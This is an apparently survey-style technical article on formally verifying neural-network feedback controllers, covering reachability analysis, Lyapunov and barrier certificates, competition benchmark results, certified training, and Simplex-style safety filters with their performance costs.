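With several state variables, a verifier that stores each reachable set as a box can compute bounds that are much too wide, even for an exact linear plant. Suppose the plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45° at each step, starting from the square in which both coordinates lie in [−1, 1]. The true set rotates without growing and is back where it started after eight steps. But the smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original, so if the verifier draws a new box after every step, its bounds reach ±16 after eight steps.

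Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this wrapping error. It can be avoided by expressing later states as linear functions of the starting state and computing a box only at the end. The eight rotations then cancel and the bounds return to ±1. This treats the whole run as one very deep network, which takes more computation, so their verifier uses boxes by default and switches to the linear formulas at steps where a check fails. The verifier can also split the range of the state partway through a run. On two benchmarks, with the same number of parts, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer.

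A single split can decide many on-off choices over a long run. The two-neuron controller makes 20 such choices in ten steps, which gives about a million possible patterns, but splitting at zero decides all of them because a state that starts positive stays positive. In most systems the neurons switch at different moments, so one split decides far fewer choices. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) found that the complexity of an exact reachable set grows in proportion to the total number of undecided ReLUs over all layers and time steps. Its method therefore treats a chosen number of them exactly and relaxes the rest.

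Verification can also get harder as the number of steps grows. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied networks at most four neurons wide that repeatedly take their own output as input. Deciding whether such a loop can reach a given region is NP-complete if the number of steps is comparable to the length of the problem's description. If the number of steps can be exponentially larger, the problem is NEXP-complete, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

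Even with a very simple plant, no algorithm can determine in general whether a neural-network control loop will ever reach a given set of states. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this with a plant that merely copies the command into the state. The three state variables hold a line number and two counters, and at each step the network carries out one instruction of a simple program. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. Programs of this kind can perform any computation, so determining whether the loop ever reaches the line marked "stop" would require solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do in general.

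These undecidability proofs rely on unlimited time and on either counters of unlimited size or numbers of unlimited precision. A rule that covers five seconds of driving avoids the problem. Some individual loops can also be proved safe forever, as the two-neuron example was. The results rule out a universal method, so designers who want a guarantee without a time limit have to find an argument that suits their own system.

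### What makes strong controllers harder still

A larger network often controls better but can be harder to verify, because more of its neurons can be undecided. Nath and colleagues compared controllers of different sizes. The larger ones reproduced expert behavior more accurately and had smaller true reachable sets, but the verifier computed larger sets for them. For a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed bounds grew without limit even though the actual paths stayed bounded. The verifier did not use branch-and-bound on individual neurons, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap between the computed and true sets.

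Closed-loop verification still deals mostly with small networks. Sasaki and colleagues note that no controller in the 2026 ARCH-COMP round had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, although verifiers can handle some larger networks in isolation. They suggest that the repeated interaction between network and plant may be responsible. In their spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set grows rapidly.

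The number of state variables limits how much splitting can help. With twelve variables, cutting every side of a box in half produces 4,096 smaller boxes, and cutting every side into ten produces a trillion. Verifiers avoid some of this growth by splitting only the variables that matter most. One tool in the competition split only four of a drone model's twelve state variables and still needed 1,024 boxes.

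A controller that acts more often takes more steps to cover the same time. In a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, the controller acts every 0.02 s, so ten seconds takes about 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues think this high frequency may explain why most tools failed on the benchmark. Similarly, in the two-neuron example, if the controller acts ten times as often and each command has a tenth of the effect, the interval bound after the same total time rises from ±57.7 to about ±131, even though the true state still shrinks almost to zero.

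Cameras create a different problem, because a proof needs a precise description of the inputs it covers. For the cruise controller, this is a list of ranges for distance and speed. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 numbers, and no formula specifies which combinations show a pedestrian at dusk. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification problems, uses linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. These constraints can express the requirement that changing each pixel of one photograph by at most 1% must not change the command, but not the requirement that the car must brake for every image that contains a pedestrian.

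One way around this is to model the camera, so that each state of the car produces a known set of images. The proof then depends on the accuracy of that model, which may not account for glare or a dirty lens. A verifier would also have to analyze the camera model together with the network and the plant, which adds further errors to every step of the loop.

Generative motion planners are large models that produce a path from an image, a written instruction or both, and they combine several of these difficulties. They often have millions of parameters, but Nath and colleagues say that verification by reachable sets only works for controllers with up to a few hundred neurons. The language models that now control robots are even larger.

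Nath and colleagues verified a small neural controller that follows a fixed path from a planner, rather than verifying the planner itself. In several cases the controller had only 16 hidden neurons. Proving that a drone model with twelve state variables would follow a 100-step path without hitting an obstacle took 36 minutes. They also tested the method on a wheeled robot, using a path that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced from a photograph and a prompt. The proof covers a stated set of starting positions, limited disturbances and obstacles at known locations. It does not show that Gemini interpreted the photograph or the prompt correctly.

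## What can be proved about neural controllers today, and at what cost?

Verifiers can prove useful properties of small neural controllers, sometimes in under a second. They have succeeded on the cruise control benchmark and on a drone model with twelve state variables, but they still cannot determine whether a spacecraft controller with 512 hidden neurons obeys a speed limit. A proof takes computing time, and it may reduce performance if the designer has to train the controller differently to make the proof possible. It also may not cover problems with the sensors, the computer's rounding or the requirement itself.

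### Proofs with and without a time limit

A proof by reachable sets covers a limited time, because the verifier computes one set for each step. The proof for the cruise controller covers 50 steps and does not extend to the 51st unless the last set lies inside an earlier one.

A verifier can also work backwards from failure. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) gives every state a value equal to the smallest safety margin on the worst path that starts there. The states with a value of zero or less form the unsafe set. The paper compares this method with NNV, a verifier that propagates sets, on a simulated rover steered by a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large for a time limit of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Apart from numerical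 error in the backward calculation, the extra states are safe, but NNV cannot prove it. But the backward method needs a grid over all possible states, which took a million points for the rover's three variables and would take 10²⁴ for a drone's twelve.

A certificate avoids following the loop through time. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like a store of energy that the loop keeps draining. If g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller and x* is the target state, the conditions are

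V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 everywhere else, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), so that without control it drifts away from zero, and suppose its command cannot exceed 1 in size. The two-neuron network

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

outputs −x when x is between −1 and 1, and otherwise stays at the limit. From x = 1.8 the state goes to 1.7, 1.55, 1.325 and 0.99, and then halves at every step. From 2.2 it goes to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.675 and never returns, because the command is too weak. The loop therefore converges only from states between −2 and 2, its region of attraction. With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the third condition holds up to about 1.81.

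A verifier such as α,β-CROWN works on boxes, and demanding that V decrease throughout a box would often fail even when a good certificate exists. In the example, the box [−3, 3] contains states that escape. Li and colleagues solve this by asking the verifier to show that every x in the box B satisfies at least one of two conditions:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is in B

With ρ = 3.24, the first condition does not apply to any state at least 1.8 from zero. From any closer state, V decreases and the next state stays in the box, so V remains below ρ and the same argument applies at every later step. V falls by at least 10% per step, so it halves within seven steps. The proof holds for all future steps and covers 90% of the true region of attraction.

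To check these inequalities, the verifier treats V, the plant and the controller as one function, then bounds it and splits the box as it would for a network alone. It usually has to leave out a tiny region around the target, because both sides of the inequality approach zero there and even slightly loose bounds make the check fail. The proof then shows only that the state gets close to the target, which is enough for most purposes.

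A barrier function h proves safety without requiring convergence. It is zero or positive on the states the designer wants to allow, and the controller must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h for every state with h ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

Under this condition h cannot shrink faster than h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. The verifier checks that every state in a box either has h < 0 or satisfies the inequality.

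In cruise control, a natural choice for h is the margin in the safety rule, h = d − 10 − 1.4v, where d is the distance and v the car's own speed. If the controller could set the acceleration a directly, the condition would become

a ≤ (v_lead − v + αh)/1.4.

If α = 0.5 and the lead car is 7 m/s slower, the following car may still accelerate at up to 0.36 m/s² with a margin of 15 m, but must brake at 5 m/s² or more once no margin is left. If the lead car were 14 m/s slower, again with no margin, the required braking would be 10 m/s². A car that can manage only 8 m/s² could not brake that hard, so this h would not work as a barrier at those speeds. The designer would need a function that requires more distance when the gap is closing quickly.

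Finding a suitable certificate function is often the hardest part. Many researchers train a second neural network as the certificate, together with the controller. If training fails to produce a valid certificate, the controller may still be safe.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

For the 2026 ARCH-COMP round, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four current tools that use reachable sets on 12 benchmarks with small networks, all run on the same hardware. The table gives the time each tool took to complete a proof on some of the benchmarks, with a dash where there is no reported result.

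| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | undecided |
| Double pendulum, first controller | undecided | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | – | no proof |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |

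All four tools verified cruise control, but immrax modelled the controller as updating its command continuously rather than every 0.1 s as in the benchmark.

The quadrotor has to climb to about one metre and stay there. CORA proved this about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, while JuliaReach succeeded only after its team narrowed the starting range 100-fold in each of six variables, leaving a trillionth of the original volume. On the double pendulum, it was CORA that produced an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result therefore often reflects the verifier's method rather than a fault in the controller, and designers may benefit from trying several tools.

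Spacecraft docking remained unsolved. The craft's speed must stay within 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this rule, which is nonlinear, while the plant and the controller are fairly simple. The proof also needs tight bounds, because at the worst corner of the starting range the craft moves at 0.396 m/s where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and overestimating its speed by 2% would make the proof fail. JuliaReach did prove that the craft obeys the rule when its team halved the range of starting velocities. CORA similarly verified the cart that balances a pole, but only for 40% of the starting range in each of four variables, or less than 3% of the starting volume.

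The tools also showed that several controllers break their rules. An airplane controller did so within seven control steps when it started from one corner of the permitted range. Because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors, CORA confirms a violation by recomputing the failing run with reachable sets.

The lists of proved, refuted and undecided cases barely changed from 2025. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. These times exclude the human effort of preparing a proof. CORA's team tuned its settings for every benchmark, and JuliaReach's team chose by hand how to divide the starting states, so an engineer with a new controller should expect to spend much longer than the times in the table.

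### Networks checked in isolation

A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests verifiers on networks without a plant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a round with seven ranked tools and 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. In a typical problem, the verifier must determine whether any small change to the pixels of a given image can alter the network's classification. α,β-CROWN, on which CROWN-Reach builds, came first, and CORA came fourth.

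The networks in VNN-COMP can be far larger than those in ARCH-COMP. One set of problems uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, compared with 1,821 in the cruise controller. But a question about one image covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the verifier analyzes the network only once, so its errors do not compound as they do in a closed loop. A good VNN-COMP result is therefore weak evidence that a tool could verify the same network used as a controller.

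VNN-COMP is stricter about tuning, because teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final tests. It also deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer, while a correct one earns 10. Verifiers are complicated programs that can contain bugs, and a false proof is more dangerous than no answer.

### Training a controller to be verifiable

Two networks that issue identical commands can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Between −1 and 1, the network in the Lyapunov example outputs exactly −x. So does −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two-neuron network whose bounds under linear relaxation became 58 times too wide after ten steps. Both neurons in that network can be on or off. In the Lyapunov network, one neuron's input, x + 1, is never negative and the other's, x − 1, is never positive. One neuron is therefore always on and the other always off, so the bounds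 are exact without any splitting. Replacing the two-neuron network with the Lyapunov network would make the proof trivial without changing performance. At least in principle, a designer can sometimes make a controller easier to verify this way.

The navigation benchmark tests this idea on trained networks. A robot starts near the point (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal area around the origin after six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The other was trained using a set of nearby states for each update, which favoured networks that behave well across the set.

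CORA verified the first controller in 412 s and the second, which was trained on sets, in 2.3 s, a 181-fold difference. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the second controller and divided the starting range into 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller. Training on sets made verification easier with all three tools, but how much easier depended heavily on the tool, and the comparison covers only one pair of networks on one task.

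A more direct method, *certified training*, puts the verifier's bounds into the training objective. If a proof requires some function to be positive over a region, the designer divides the region into boxes, and the verifier computes a lower bound on the function in each. A box with a positive bound adds nothing to the loss, while a box with a bound of −0.2 adds 0.2. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so training can adjust the weights to raise them. If a box's bound stays negative, the training program splits the box and continues.

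The usual alternative to certified training is to search for counterexamples and add them to the training data. This corrects the violations it finds but does not train the network to have tight bounds. Li and colleagues report that, on a two-dimensional quadrotor, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) showed on a simulated pendulum that counterexamples can still help (*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*). They trained a controller together with a storage function, which resembles a Lyapunov function but also limits how strongly a disturbance can affect the state. They then measured the area of starting angles and speeds for which a verifier could prove the property.

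| Method | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, no training | 0.16 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 | 9 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate | 10.8 | 36 min |
| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate and controller | 12.5 | 32 min |

The final certified area is 78 times the first, mostly because of the change of verifier. With the same controller and certificate, α,β-CROWN certified an area 51 times as large as the matrix-inequality method did, and training then increased it by a factor of 1.52. The matrix-inequality method certifies a smaller area because it replaces the sine in the pendulum's equation, and the limit on its motor, with quadratic inequalities. Many other functions satisfy the same inequalities, and the proof has to hold for all of them.

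A better verifier could have improved this result only slightly. A search for counterexamples found violations for the final controller and certificate once the area exceeded 13.1. The largest provable area therefore lies between 12.5 and 13.1, so loose bounds reduced the proved area by at most 5%.

Training for verifiability also works on a larger plant. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller and a certificate in 644 s for a quadrotor with ten state variables. The certificate proves contraction, meaning that any two paths of the closed loop approach each other, so if the planned flight is one of these paths, the drone converges to it.

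To prove contraction over a region, the verifier has to check a 10-by-10 matrix whose entries each lie in a known range. Trying every combination of extreme values would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, about 10³⁰, but a theorem from 1994 reduces the number to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. An earlier method, from Davydov (2025), *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, needed even less computation. But its test can reject matrices that satisfy the condition, and Davydov tried it only on a pendulum.

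The quadrotor result is weaker than it may sound. The certificate uses its own measure of distance, which can differ from ordinary distance by a factor that varies with position and direction. With the settings Harapanahalli and colleagues chose, the guarantee allows the drone's ordinary distance from the plan to grow about sevenfold at first, and the guaranteed limit takes roughly 20 s to fall below the starting distance. The proof also assumes that the drone can carry out any command and stays inside the certified region. Some simulated flights left that region, but the controller brought them back.

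### The missing performance figures

None of these studies reports control performance before and after training for verifiability. Sasaki and colleagues give verification times for the two navigation controllers, but no cost or reward. Junnarkar and colleagues report the certified area, and Harapanahalli and colleagues show successful flights but do not compare them with flights by an ordinarily trained network. The computing time needed for proofs about small controllers is therefore fairly well documented, but any loss of performance is not.

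In the navigation task, both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal on time from every starting state, so training on sets did not make the robot worse at its basic task. The training might still make the robot use more energy or steer less smoothly.

For the rover, Lin and colleagues compared a model predictive controller, stored as a table of commands, with a neural network trained to copy it. The network's unsafe set was consistently larger. Imitation errors and loose bounds on the network both contributed to the difference, but the experiment does not separate their effects. A designer who chose the network would have to accept a smaller set of provably safe starting states.

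A proper test would train two networks of the same size for the same plant and cost function, one in the ordinary way and one for verifiability, and compare both their performance on that cost function and the strength of the guarantees proved for them. It would need several such pairs, because two training runs with identical settings can also differ in performance.

### Errors in the plant model

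A verification result can depend on how the model treats the timing of commands. In ARCH-COMP's single pendulum benchmark, the controller has to bring the pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does when it holds each command for 0.05 s. The same controller failed in immrax, whose model differed only in updating commands continuously, and a simulation from one corner of the starting range confirmed the violation. Holding commands is closer to how digital controllers work, so the more realistic model gave the better result here, but it may not for other controllers.

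One remedy is to prove the property for a whole family of plants. In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues allowed the motor's output to differ from the command by up to 25%, in any way that depends on the command. Their proof covers a motor that is always 25% too weak and one whose strength varies. Training and verification took almost two hours, and the certified area was 8.1, about ten times the area that matrix inequalities could certify.

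Matrix inequalities remain useful for deep networks when the plant is linear. Detailed versions grow with the total number of neurons. The simplest versions reduce the network to one number, the most it can amplify a change in its input, and so lose most of the information about how the network interacts with the plant. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) develops a test with an intermediate level of detail. The size of its main inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the number of layers, and the test can account for delays and other dynamics missing from the model.

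Both approaches require the engineer to specify a set of possible model errors. If the real error falls outside this set, for instance because a propeller breaks, the proof no longer applies.

### Sensing and perception

Proofs about controllers usually assume that the measurements are exact or have a bounded error. Engineers can't derive such a bound from a camera's design, so they have to estimate it from data. Lin and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Drifting 10 m from the centreline counts as a failure.

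Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of them. In the proof, they assumed the worst error within those limits at every moment for 20 s instead of analyzing the images. The aircraft was provably safe with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, but other controllers with the same formula and different gains were safe.

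Whether 99.68% is enough depends on how the errors are spread over time. If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. Most of those runs would probably still be safe, since one bad estimate does little harm and the proof assumes the worst permitted error throughout. But real errors tend to persist. Low sun could distort every image for several seconds, and the simulated test images may not have included that.

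### Rounding on real hardware

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds every result, and different software can round differently. VNN-COMP's organisers found this when they checked the counterexamples that tools had submitted. Some of the submitted outputs differed from those the organisers got by running the same network on the same input in standard software, so they decided to ignore the submitted outputs and recompute them. Verifiers have the same problem because they also round. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding.

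Fixed-point arithmetic, which many small control computers use, stores each number as a multiple of a fixed increment, so it rounds more coarsely. A designer can allow for this by proving that the loop tolerates a certain error in the command, then choosing an increment small enough to keep the rounding error within that limit. In the Lyapunov example, the worst certified state, 1.8, leads to 1.7, so the command can be wrong by 0.1 at every step without the state leaving the certified range.

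The designer can divide this allowance among several sources of error. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.05, the command is also off by at most 0.05, because the network's output never changes by more than its input does. Storing commands as multiples of 1/16 adds an error of at most 1/32, or about 0.03, which leaves almost 0.02 for rounding inside the network. The loop then stays within the certified range on cheap hardware, although it may settle near zero rather than at zero.

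When a proof allows for a certain amount of rounding error, the engineer still has to show that the errors on the actual chip stay within that allowance. A controller with little margin may need more precise arithmetic, which is slower.

### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof can also concern the wrong requirement. ARCH-COMP includes a system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The full requirement is that the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, whichever of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot handle so many possibilities efficiently, so the organisers allow proofs that assume either that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or that the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

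The pilot's choice of acceleration decides the result when the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, and found a violation for one who always picks the worst. JuliaReach tested only the middle choice, so its results alone would have suggested that the system was safe. Better verifiers can't catch this kind of mistake. Someone who understands how pilots behave has to compare the formal statement with what the system is supposed to do.

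### Probabilistic guarantees

When a network is too large for a proof, a designer can settle for a probabilistic guarantee. NNV includes a method for this based on conformal prediction, which Kaulen and colleagues note scales better to large networks and inputs.

An engineer could record 999 closed-loop runs and note the smallest safety margin in each. If the next run comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the new run's margin falls below all the others is at most one in 1,000. The argument does not depend on the size of the network or how it works, so it also applies to a language model that controls a robot. This 0.1% bound is lower than the 0.3% from the 3/n rule because it is an average over all the sets of 999 runs the engineer might record, while the 3/n bound has to hold for 95% of those sets.

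Like other bounds from random runs, this one does not cover the worst case. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of the rover with random position errors from every starting state on their grid. The simulations missed many states from which a collision was possible, because a collision required the errors to keep pushing the rover in the same direction. A misaligned camera or an attacker could produce such errors on the first run, but independent random errors rarely would. If a collision required an error in the worst tenth of its range at each of 50 steps, random errors would cause one once in 10⁵⁰ runs.

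## Can a verified safeguard protect an unverified controller without losing performance?

A designer can limit what a neural controller's commands do to the plant without proving that the controller is safe. A safeguard checks the commands, and a simple backup controller takes over when a command could make failure unavoidable. Only the check and the backup need to be verified, so the network can be any size. In theory, such a system can perform as well as the best safe controller. In practice, one delivery robot kept nearly all of its learned controller's speed advantage on a gently curving track and almost none on a track with sharp turns.

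### Simplex and safety filters

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The high-performance controller, often a neural network, does the work and needs no proof. The backup controller is slower or more cautious, but the designer has shown that it can bring the plant back to normal operation from any state in a known recovery region. A monitor determines which of the two controls the plant. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, give a rule that amounts to four steps in each control period:

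1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would produce by the end of the period.
3. If the predicted state is inside the recovery region, the command goes to the actuators. Otherwise the backup takes over.
4. Once in control, the backup stays there for at least a fixed dwell time, so that the plant can settle before the high-performance controller returns.

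A safety filter checks each of the learned controller's commands individually. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with either the backup's command or the closest safe alternative. The learned controller can resume control at the next step.

Filters differ in how they represent the safe states, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains. One kind computes the whole safe set in advance and looks up each state. Another uses a barrier function, a certificate that puts an inequality on each command. A predictive filter stores only a small safe set, such as the states in which the plant is at rest, and searches at every step for a path to it. This reduces design work but requires more computation while the plant is running.

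### What the designer has to prove

Failure can be unavoidable from a state that is not itself a failure, such as that of a car one metre from a wall at full speed. The largest safe set, written Ω*, excludes such states. It is the largest set that contains no failure states and in which every state has at least one command that keeps the plant inside the set, whatever disturbance occurs. No fixed control rule can guarantee that the plant avoids failure from a state outside Ω*. If one could, adding the states it passes through to Ω* would give a larger set with the same property, which contradicts the definition.

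The safety proof for a filter is short. The plant starts in the set, and the filter allows a proposed command only if it leads to another state in the set. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a backup command that keeps the plant in the set, so the plant never leaves. This holds however the network chooses its commands, even if its training failed or an attacker controls it. It also holds for any smaller set in which the backup can keep the plant. The designer therefore has to prove that the backup can keep the plant in the chosen set, under a stated model of the plant, but doesn't have to prove anything about the network.

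Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stopped obstacle. A car at speed v that brakes at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the engineer has proved that the brakes can deliver 5 m/s², the filter can let the car hold its speed until 40 m from the obstacle. If the engineer can prove only 3 m/s² for the same brakes, the filter has to start braking at 67 m. Braking at 40 m would be just as safe, so the weaker proof reduces performance by making the car brake 27 m earlier than necessary. Counting from 67 m, the car stops at the obstacle after 5.3 s with the stronger proof and 6.7 s with the weaker one.

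The filter applies this test to every command. Suppose it runs every 0.1 s, the proved braking is 5 m/s² and the car is 42.5 m away, travelling at 20 m/s. Holding that speed would leave 40.5 m at the next check, and stopping would take 40 m, so the command passes. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 40.49 m, but the car would then be travelling at 20.2 m/s and need 40.8 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead.

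Overestimating the car's braking is dangerous. If the filter assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², the car starts braking 40 m from the obstacle and hits it at 12.6 m/s.

### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering a controller's commands need not limit how well it can learn, as many researchers have assumed it must. The proof applies to a perfect filter, which always outputs a safe command and never changes a command that was already safe. If a controller is trained by reinforcement learning with a perfect filter in place, and the same filter stays on afterwards, then an expected reward within ε of the best possible under the filter is also within ε of the best that any safe controller can achieve.

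The proof compares two equations. Let V(x) be the highest expected reward obtainable from state x, with each later step discounted by a factor γ below 1. Let r be the reward, x′ the next state, E the average over random disturbances, and φ(x, u) the command that leaves the filter when the controller proposes u. For a controller that may choose only safe commands,

V(x) = max over safe u of [r(x, u) + γ·E V(x′)].

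For a controller that may propose anything but acts through the filter,

V(x) = max over all u of [r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ·E V(x′)].

The filter outputs only safe commands, and it can output any safe command because it does not alter safe commands. Both maxima therefore range over the same options. With discounting and bounded rewards, an equation of this form has exactly one solution, so the best reward is the same in both cases.

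The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The largest safe set is not empty, and the filter represents it exactly.
- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The plant, the reward and the filter do not change over time.
- Rewards are bounded.

To reach the optimum in practice, the learning algorithm also has to converge to it, which usually requires enough exploration.

To guarantee that a drone is safe under every possible disturbance, the designer has to assume a maximum strength for gusts of wind. Engineers often model gusts with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to a gust of any strength. Under that model, usually no state of a drone near an obstacle would be safe forever.

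The theorem also compares the filtered controller only with other safe controllers. If a racing drone gains half a second by taking a line that sometimes ends in a crash, a perfect filter removes that gain, and a better proof would not restore it. The theorem does not cover a controller trained without the filter and given it later, although many engineers would like to use filters this way.

### Imperfect filters

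Oh and colleagues say the standard way to compute the largest safe set is feasible only up to about six continuous state variables, so they used approximate filters in their experiments. They ran these in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, using a small wheeled car that receives 40 or 72 sensor readings. In one task the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall.

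Oh and colleagues tested two filters that share a learned backup controller. One simulates the proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and accepts the command if the car comes to rest safely. The other uses a neural network to estimate whether the state is safe. They trained each method five times, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter with the neural estimate allowed some, but fewer than occurred in training without a filter. With both filters, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered controller. On the circle task, the simulating filter led to a clearly higher reward and faster learning, probably because the car spent less of its training time running into walls. An unfiltered controller could in principle learn to drive the same way, so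 its lower reward means training had not found the best behavior.

These results agree with the theorem but do not fully test it. The simulating filter predicts the car's motion with the same simulator that then moves the car, so its model has no error. The comparison also leaves out the backup's training, which took two million steps, at least 13 times as many as the training of the controller it protects. A designer can reuse the backup for other tasks on the same plant, as long as the definition of failure stays the same.

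The proof also holds for a filter that covers only part of the safe set, provided the backup can keep the plant in that part. A fully trained controller then matches the best controller that stays within the smaller set. In the braking example, a car whose filter assumes braking at 3 m/s² will need 1.3 s longer however long its controller trains. A filter that treats some unsafe states as safe has no such guarantee, and its errors cause violations, as the neural estimate's errors did in Safety Gymnasium.

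Small errors can also add up over a long run. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that accounts for the cost of future interventions, and it proves a limit on their total. But that limit can grow with the length of the run, so a small approximation error does not guarantee a small total loss.

Cameras add another source of error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) considers systems that plan using a learned summary of images and other measurements. These systems never directly observe the plant's true state, which is what defines the safe set. The safeguard therefore still needs reliable information about that state, even though it removes the need for a proof about the controller.

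### What Simplex cost a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues measured how a safeguard affected the performance of a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. Their backup used pure pursuit, a classical method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path, and they limited it to 0.5 m/s. The learned controller could drive at up to 1 m/s. The table gives average speed and largest deviation from the path over 30 runs per track.

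| Controller | Square track | Curved track |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.490 m/s, 0.54 m | 0.498 m/s, 0.20 m |
| Learned controller alone | 0.730 m/s, 1.38 m | 0.544 m/s, 0.23 m |
| Learned controller in Simplex | 0.492 m/s, 0.71 m | 0.543 m/s, 0.19 m |
| Regulated pure pursuit alone | 0.949 m/s, 0.73 m | 0.995 m/s, 0.34 m |

On the curved track, the monitor rarely intervened, so the safeguard barely reduced performance. On the square track, the safeguard removed 99% of the learned controller's speed advantage over the backup. No safe controller could have matched that full advantage, because the learned controller broke the 1 m rule when it drove alone.

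The dwell time explains much of the rest. Jäger and colleagues set it to 12.45 s, the longest the backup took to settle in any simulation from the recovery region. The robot covers about 6 m in that time at the backup's speed, and the straight sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 m long. After each sharp turn that triggered a switch, the robot therefore drove most of the next side at the backup's slow speed.

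Regulated pure pursuit (last row of the table), a standard variant that adjusts its speed to the curve, was faster than the learned controller on both tracks and stayed within 1 m without a safeguard. This weakens the case for learning on this robot, which would have gained more from a better classical controller than from a better monitor. However, the 1 m result comes from 30 test runs per track and doesn't guarantee that the robot will always stay within that limit.

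The recovery region in this study was also unproven. Jäger and colleagues estimated it from 1,190,700 simulations, which started from 11,907 states on 100 random paths. The largest deviation in the region was 0.681 m. For a learned controller whose training they stopped early, Simplex reduced the largest deviation on the square track from 2.75 m to 0.94 m. This met the 1 m rule but exceeded the predicted 0.681 m because the random paths had no turns as sharp as those on the track.

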